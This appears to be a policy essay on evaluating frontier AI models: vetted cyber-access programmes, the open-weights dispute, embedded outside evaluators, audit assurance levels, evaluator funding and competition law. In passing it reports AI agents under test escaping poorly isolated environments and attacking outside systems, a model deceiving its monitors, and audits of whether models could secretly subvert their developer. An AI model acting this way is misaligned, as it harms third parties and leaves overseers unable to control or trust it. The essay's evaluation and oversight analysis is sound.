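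Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a small developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of at least one break-in. This estimate is very rough because the runs weren't independent, and four of the six came from the same faulty scenario. A developer could have several break-ins in an afternoon if one test were badly configured, or might have none in years if its tests were properly sealed.

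Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. It had switched them off to measure the models' full ability, so the main protection left was the isolation of the test. Two specialised companies each failed to check that isolation properly. When a small developer hires an outside tester, the contract should therefore specify who checks the internet connection before every run, who watches each run and who can stop it.

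The developer also needs to keep complete records. Anthropic could find its incidents months later because it still had the transcripts and could search them. A start-up that deletes its logs to save storage might never learn that its model had attacked someone.

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, has reported similar incidents in which agents under test gained unauthorised access to sensitive data held by Indian organisations, according to Singh in *CERT-In Gets Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Some of the victims' weaknesses were simple, such as publicly accessible credentials. Safer test sites and better basic security at potential victims would both reduce the damage.

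### Who gets vetted access?

Anthropic and OpenAI share their models' cyber abilities mainly through vetted access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations in its Project Glasswing access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software matters most to others, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

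A small non-profit could qualify under this rule if enough people depended on its code, but an ordinary small business couldn't, however good its security team. Anthropic also required every new partner to meet its security standards before getting access.

On 6 October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its older scheme for security professionals. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work and that the new programme offers three levels of access. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), has two levels. The table shows the terms that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI listed in late 2026.

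| Level | Who can apply | What approved users receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Fewer blocks on incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The same, plus authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | The fewest restrictions |
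| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults with a paid account | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |

Small firms and open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, can get into the lower levels. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, and organisations must confirm that they use measures such as multi-factor authentication. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. A careful company of 30 people could meet all these requirements.

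The higher levels are harder to reach. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team level if it has been in business for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. It reviews every application for the Specialized level with the US government and sets no target time for those decisions. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that existing Glasswing members will move into this level.

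At OpenAI, users at the lower level also get no reduction in refusals on the newest models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but not on GPT-6.2 Sol or any version of the flagship Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduction to Astra. For now, an individual researcher has to choose between the newest model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

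Both companies normally let users apply their access only to their own security work. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to pass their access on to customers, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves some services for customers case by case, provided that the customers can't give instructions to the model themselves. A small security company that protects others therefore has to pass two reviews.

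These rules give the two laboratories a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A smaller AI developer that wants to secure its servers with these tools has to apply to its competitors for access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. An independent appeals body would make this power easier to accept and would especially help small applicants that can't call an account manager.

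### Do maintainers get enough help?

Open-source maintainers often lack money as well as access. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation welcomed the project partly because advanced security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and warned that access means little if the cost is too high.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular security scans. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and maintainers.

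Maintainers can't yet count on a share of OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or access to a model. According to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, OpenAI will prioritise American organisations and hasn't defined who qualifies among independent projects. A credit costs OpenAI less than its face value because OpenAI supplies the computing time itself.

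More access may not help much if nobody has time to fix what the models find. Some Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. But unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that partners counted the vulnerabilities themselves and that Anthropic hasn't published what share they have fixed.

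OpenAI reported that its joint project with the security firm Trail of Bits had identified 858 possible flaws in 41 open-source projects by early October. The project had produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143, or about one for every six possible flaws. Some findings may have been false alarms, and others may still have been waiting for review. Even so, the figures suggest that volunteer maintainers need tested repairs, and an expert to discuss them with, more than they need another list of problems.

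Vetted access solves only part of the problem for AI developers. It can help a small developer protect its servers or investigate a break-in, but neither programme supplies tests for the developer's own models, and both cover only cybersecurity.

Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people instruct a powerful model directly, and that giving them only a particular output, such as a patch, is much less risky. An evaluator could apply the same approach to a hazardous test. The developer would submit its model and receive a result without seeing the questions.

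### Do open models help defenders or attackers more?

On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 100 partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, Mistral and Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is Hugging Face, which used an open model after closed models refused to analyse the attack. Defenders who run their own models also keep their data private and don't depend on a single supplier.

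Many of the same companies had just signed a letter to American policymakers in support of open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic didn't. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, acknowledges that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories think attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so the right response is to give defenders comparable models.

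Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. He supports open models without dangerous capabilities and opposes a ban on Chinese ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he thinks such a ban would do little against the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

In his reply, which Anthropic published, he disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence is slower there, because a vaccine takes months to develop, produce and deliver, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

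Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts them. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like Anthropic from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. Their interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that either argument is wrong.

Others consider it too late to restrict access. A writer in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to improve the security of public and private systems instead. That is good advice whichever side is right about open models, but delaying access can still help a lot if defenders use the time to secure their systems.

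### How much a delay is worth

Z.ai tried such a delay in August. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks before publishing them under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai's controls no longer applied once the weights were public.

A simple calculation shows what this might achieve. Suppose a defender needs *P* days to find and repair a flaw with a new model, an attacker needs *A* days to find and use it, and the defender gets the model *H* days earlier. The defender is then exposed for

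*P − A − H*

days, or not at all if the result is negative. If repairs take 45 days and an attack takes 5, a defender without a head start is exposed for 40 days. Z.ai's two weeks would cut this to 26. Glasswing's first partners had a similarly capable model more than four months before Z.ai published its weights, which would have been plenty of time.

These numbers are invented, and real repairs can take much longer, but the example shows why the choice of partners matters. A hospital outside both programmes gets no head start of its own, though it benefits if its software suppliers are partners and it installs their patches quickly. In biology, *P* could be so long that even a head start of several months would help little.

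### Models with their safeguards removed

A November 2026 report supports Amodei's concern that developers can't maintain safeguards on open models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November.

Some of their creators advertised them for cyberattacks. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 in October but left others up, and didn't answer questions about how it chose which to remove. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either purpose, so the company has a lot of room to interpret the policy.

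The count shows how easy these models are to find, but we can't infer much about harm from it without knowing how many of the 6,500 are capable enough to matter and how many people have used one in an attack. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys," but also said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. Hosting therefore probably makes the most difference to people with less skill.

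Defenders can also benefit from a model that doesn't refuse. But Hugging Face analysed its own break-in with GLM-5.2, and neither company's account of the incident mentions a version with its safeguards removed. If ordinary open models are usually enough for this work, a host could remove models advertised for attacks without hindering defenders much.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

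Help Net Security reports that Amodei thinks rigorous testing before release should determine whether an open model raises the risk. Such tests are necessary, but they mostly measure what a model can do, while the dispute is about who benefits more from that capability.

Researchers could measure this directly in controlled trials. They could give attackers and defenders of different skill levels an open model, a closed model with vetted access, or no model, and have them work on the same simulated networks. If hospital staff with an open model fixed vulnerabilities faster than unskilled attackers with the same model could exploit them, that would support the Alliance's position. If the attackers gained more, that would support Amodei's. In biology, researchers would have to use harmless substitute tasks for both sides.

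Records of real attacks would show whether the trials were realistic. National cyber agencies could record which model an attacker used, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model. They would often have to guess, because only the criminal can see the logs of a model on their own computer. Figures on how quickly organisations repair flaws would be easier to collect, and Anthropic could start by publishing them for the 129,000 vulnerabilities.

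Open-weight models could help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity and still be too dangerous to release if they had advanced biological abilities. A single policy for or against open weights would then be wrong for one of the two fields.

### Three levels of sharing for a 30-person company

Suppose a company with 30 employees has trained a model and wants to publish its weights. It has good engineers but no biologist, and it needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests it might use fall into three levels.

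| Level | What belongs there | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | Testing software, benchmarks of general biology and ordinary laboratory skills, written procedures | Everything, including the answers |
| Material for vetted users | Harder question sets, expert red-teaming, uplift studies with harmless substitute tasks | Results by broad subject, with details for a few named employees |
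| Tests only a government should run | Tests that use classified facts or try to obtain complete instructions for a weapon | A judgement on the risk and the changes needed |

The company should start with the public tools. Two engineers could run the benchmarks on AISI's free platform, Inspect, in about two weeks, for roughly $20,000 in staff time. They should also test a version trained not to refuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can make one. If the model does clearly worse than open models that people already have, publishing it probably adds little risk.

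Screening saves a lot of expert work but misses some dangerous models. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and public tests flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The tests flag 9 dangerous and 38 harmless models, so experts examine 47 models instead of 200, but one dangerous model passes. Since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, a national body should also examine a random sample of the models that pass, and any model close to the frontier.

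If the public tests flag the company's model, an accredited evaluator should take over. The company would send its weights to the evaluator's secure computers, and one of its engineers would help get the best performance out of the model. The evaluator would keep the questions private. Three specialists working for a month would cost about $60,000 at the rate assumed earlier. The evaluator should also limit how often the company can resubmit, because a developer that could try 50 versions might train its model to pass the test without making the model safer.

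If a result were worrying, the company would send the model to a national body with access to weapons experts. CAISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2 once its weights were public, but testing after release would be too late for a biological danger. The company should therefore hold back the weights until it has the national body's answer. In the meantime, it could sell access to a filtered and monitored version if the national body agreed that this was safe. If the company's own country had no suitable institute, it would need an agreement with one abroad.

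The company may find it hard to accept a decision against publishing if officials don't explain which abilities worried them, because it couldn't check their judgement. The officials could at least name a broad subject to remove from the training data and let the company resubmit the model. A second institute, or a reviewer with a security clearance, could check that the officials had followed their own procedure.

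A bad result would also make the model's weights more attractive to thieves. The company should share details of the result only with the few employees who need them, and tighten the security of its servers before the final tests begin. While its engineers are still running the public benchmarks, it could apply for vetted access to a cyber model through Anthropic's Defense level and use the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems.

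## How do trade secrets and funding limit outside evaluation?

A company that sells access to a closed model has far more to lose from outside evaluation than a developer that is about to publish its weights anyway. Anyone who copied the closed model's weights could offer the same model without paying to train it, and a description of its training methods would help a rival build something similar. Even news of an unreleased ability or a launch date would let competitors change their plans.

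Outsiders need some of these secrets to judge a risk. An evaluator with only the finished model can measure how often it misbehaves, but has to see the training data and how the developer scored the model's answers to find out whether training rewarded the misbehaviour. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, describes this overlap between intellectual property and safety evidence as a key cause of disputes and redactions.

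### Who needs to know what, and when?

Different outsiders need different parts of what a developer keeps secret. A government that wants to prepare hospitals and banks for a new model needs a rough idea, during training, of the model's abilities and release date, but it has little need to know how the model is made. An evaluator needs versions of the model from several stages of training and conversations with the people who trained it. Rival developers mostly need a warning when someone finds a new danger or a way around a common safeguard.

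The law requires developers to share little of this early information. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The American state laws mostly don't require disclosure until release. Otherwise, outsiders learn only what their contract with the developer allows.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) reports that it had online access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and to the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed these terms, but readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

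Developers have some reason to worry about leaks, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several laboratories is an obvious target. METR has disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, so trade secrets can stay on the developer's computers. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as one on 18 September, and on 15 October it announced that a team from METR had moved in. OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire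 on 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | Has other business with Anthropic |
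| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Four months; approved staff only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

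METR has the broadest terms at Anthropic. CNA reports that METR's six staff there have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms give Anthropic less control than it first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

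Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the team embedded at the company.

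The barrier between METR's teams protects Anthropic's secrets but could also block a useful warning. If the team at one company found that a common training method taught models to deceive, the team at the other would want to know. A contract could let evaluators warn others about such a danger without naming the developer or describing its methods in detail.

Six Apollo researchers at OpenAI will examine four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, training results and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

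Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

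That last right matters a great deal. Without it, a reader couldn't distinguish a clean result from one that OpenAI had declined to support.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but many safety researchers don't think the November agreements provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

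Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the outside teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz thinks the larger omission is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though he still considers the projects valuable and the evaluators credible.

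OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a procedure for getting official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

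OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But by November, Anthropic's agreement with METR had shown that a large laboratory could give an evaluator broader access and keep less control over what it publishes. OpenAI could have offered at least one evaluator similar terms. Anthropic's arrangement is also still largely unproven, since Anthropic chose the evaluators and only METR is known to have these terms. How Anthropic handles the first finding that seriously embarrasses it will be a better test of the arrangement than the contract.

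The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three now say the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

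Dismissed employees have a reason to be critical, and OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds to dismiss them. Even so, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could also promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an embedded evaluator's questions honestly. This promise would cost a small company nothing and would be especially useful there, because in a firm of 30 people everyone can guess who talked.

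### How much confidence can an audit give?

"Embedded" describes where an evaluator works but gives little indication of how far to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clearer. It defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information.

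At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as the starting point for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

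AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to assume even less and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet. Researchers would first need better ways to examine sensitive material, such as having an AI system summarise documents that auditors can't read themselves.

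Based on the published terms, METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's evaluators will see some material well beyond what an ordinary test provides, such as training records, but each will examine only a small area. Together, the four projects don't amount to an audit of the company if nobody examines how it decides to release a model.

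The levels also apply to many smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best open-weight models are an estimated three to eight months behind, so Z.ai and Moonshot would both need at least an AAL-1 audit. Open weights would make part of the audit cheap, but auditors would still need each company's cooperation to examine its training data, security and decisions.

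An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They suggest periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. This is better than an annual report, but it requires more funding.

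Many of the paper's contributors come from organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well but would also benefit if more companies had to commission audits.

### Who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about five times the budget of Britain's AISI.

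Accenture has another interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude could hurt a business that other parts of Accenture are building. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on evaluator independence on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership. They wrote that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition.

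The letter would also forbid payment that depends on the findings. OpenAI says it already follows this rule. According to a summary of its 2025 policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI compensates evaluators with money or subsidised computing and never makes compensation depend on a positive result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the evaluator still has a reason to keep its clients happy.

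Goodfire may face a more unusual conflict of interest, a possible sale to OpenAI. According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is some evidence of independence. But if a sale remained possible, it would be worth far more than any evaluation fee, so the contract should at least bar the two companies from negotiating one during the assessment and for some time afterwards.

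Evaluators funded by philanthropy can avoid taking payments from the developers they evaluate. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own money for its work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* also acknowledges that some companies gave METR computing credits for evaluation research. Donors fund work on the dangers that interest them, so less fashionable dangers and less famous developers may get no attention.

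Public money can pay for tests that no donor or company wants, but it exposes the evaluator to politics, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed.

Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. The largest developers would pay nearly all of a levy on revenue, as they would in a consortium. If payment were voluntary, any of them could threaten to leave after a bad report.

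Governments could therefore make the levy compulsory and let a separate board choose the evaluators. The board would need some members with experience at a developer to know which tests are worth paying for, but developers shouldn't have a majority. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, whatever the source of money, auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

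### Do the largest developers take the best evaluators?

Funding for evaluators has grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At the $20,000 per person per month assumed earlier, that would pay 100 people for about three years. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Because the $71 million consists of commitments, METR may receive it over several years, and it will also spend some of it on computing and research.

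The number of experienced people is harder to increase. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reports that Anthropic already said in July 2024 that demand for good safety evaluations exceeded supply, and that it offered to pay outside groups to develop more. By late 2026, at least six outside organisations were working on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, including METR, which worked with both companies.

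When large developers use more evaluators, smaller developers could be left with far fewer. Suppose there are 100 experienced evaluators, and the five largest developers use 12 each. That leaves 40 for 20 smaller developers, or two apiece. If the large developers increase their use by half, to 18 each, only 10 evaluators are left. The smaller developers' share falls by three quarters, to one evaluator for every two developers.

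It is hard to establish whether this is already happening, because that would require counting evaluators and the requests they turn down. The available evidence is indirect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing, and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But xAI is well funded, and a company can get a bad grade because it never asked anyone to test its models.

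Large contracts could also help smaller developers in the long run. Accenture's agreement isn't exclusive, and the people it trains at Anthropic could later work for a start-up. A published report on how one model deceived its monitors is useful to every developer.

New evaluators need time to learn, and a smaller company may release a dangerous model in the next few months. In the example, if the 90 evaluators at large developers spent a tenth of their time on smaller developers' models, they would add the equivalent of nine evaluators, nearly doubling the number available to smaller developers. Funders could require such a share as a condition of their grants, and governments could require it of any evaluator they accredit.

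An embedded team of six evaluators would overwhelm a company of 30, which might have two engineers who can explain the training process. A visit of two or three weeks before each major release, under a standard contract, seems more realistic. The evaluators could return after a serious incident. The company could keep its training records in order so that the evaluators don't spend half their time looking for them.

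### What may rivals tell each other?

Developers that pool tests or incident data also have to consider competition law, which in the United States and Europe forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Paying jointly for a biology test shouldn't normally do that, because each company still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and how much to charge.

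The risk grows as the companies share more information with each other. They may reveal their launch dates when scheduling a shared test, or an ability of their next product when explaining a result. If the three largest developers then agreed to delay their releases, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court could treat the agreement as a restriction of competition even if its purpose was safety. A common delay would be much safer legally if a government ordered it than if the companies arranged it themselves.

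OpenAI and Anthropic avoided much of this problem in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to OpenAI, they tested only publicly released models and published the results. This is a good way to find faults that a developer has overlooked, and smaller companies could copy it cheaply, but it can't find faults before a model is released.

Developers could send their incident reports and test results to an independent intermediary, which would remove names, launch dates and commercial details before warning the other developers. Suppose four developers report within a month that their agents escaped through the same piece of software. The intermediary could tell the software's maker at once and send every developer the fix, without revealing which four were affected.

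A published total can reveal a company's figure even when names are removed. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The intermediary might therefore publish totals only when at least five companies have contributed, and send urgent warnings without any figures. It should also keep written rules on what members may discuss, because an unlawful agreement is still unlawful when companies pass secrets through a third party.

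The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an obvious candidate to coordinate the sharing of tests and incident reports. Large developers already work together on safety through it, and they would probably trust it with sensitive information sooner than they would trust a new organisation. But a small company might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a body that its largest competitors run, and those competitors might not want to share expensive tests with companies that hadn't paid for them.

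Excluding smaller rivals could itself raise a competition problem if regulators or customers came to expect a test that only members could use. A separately run fund would avoid some of this. It could admit any developer that met its security rules, charge according to revenue, and employ its own staff to hold the tests and incident reports. The forum's members could contribute money and expertise without seeing other companies' results. Competition authorities could review the arrangement in advance and publish guidance, so that start-ups wouldn't have to work out alone whether they were allowed to join.
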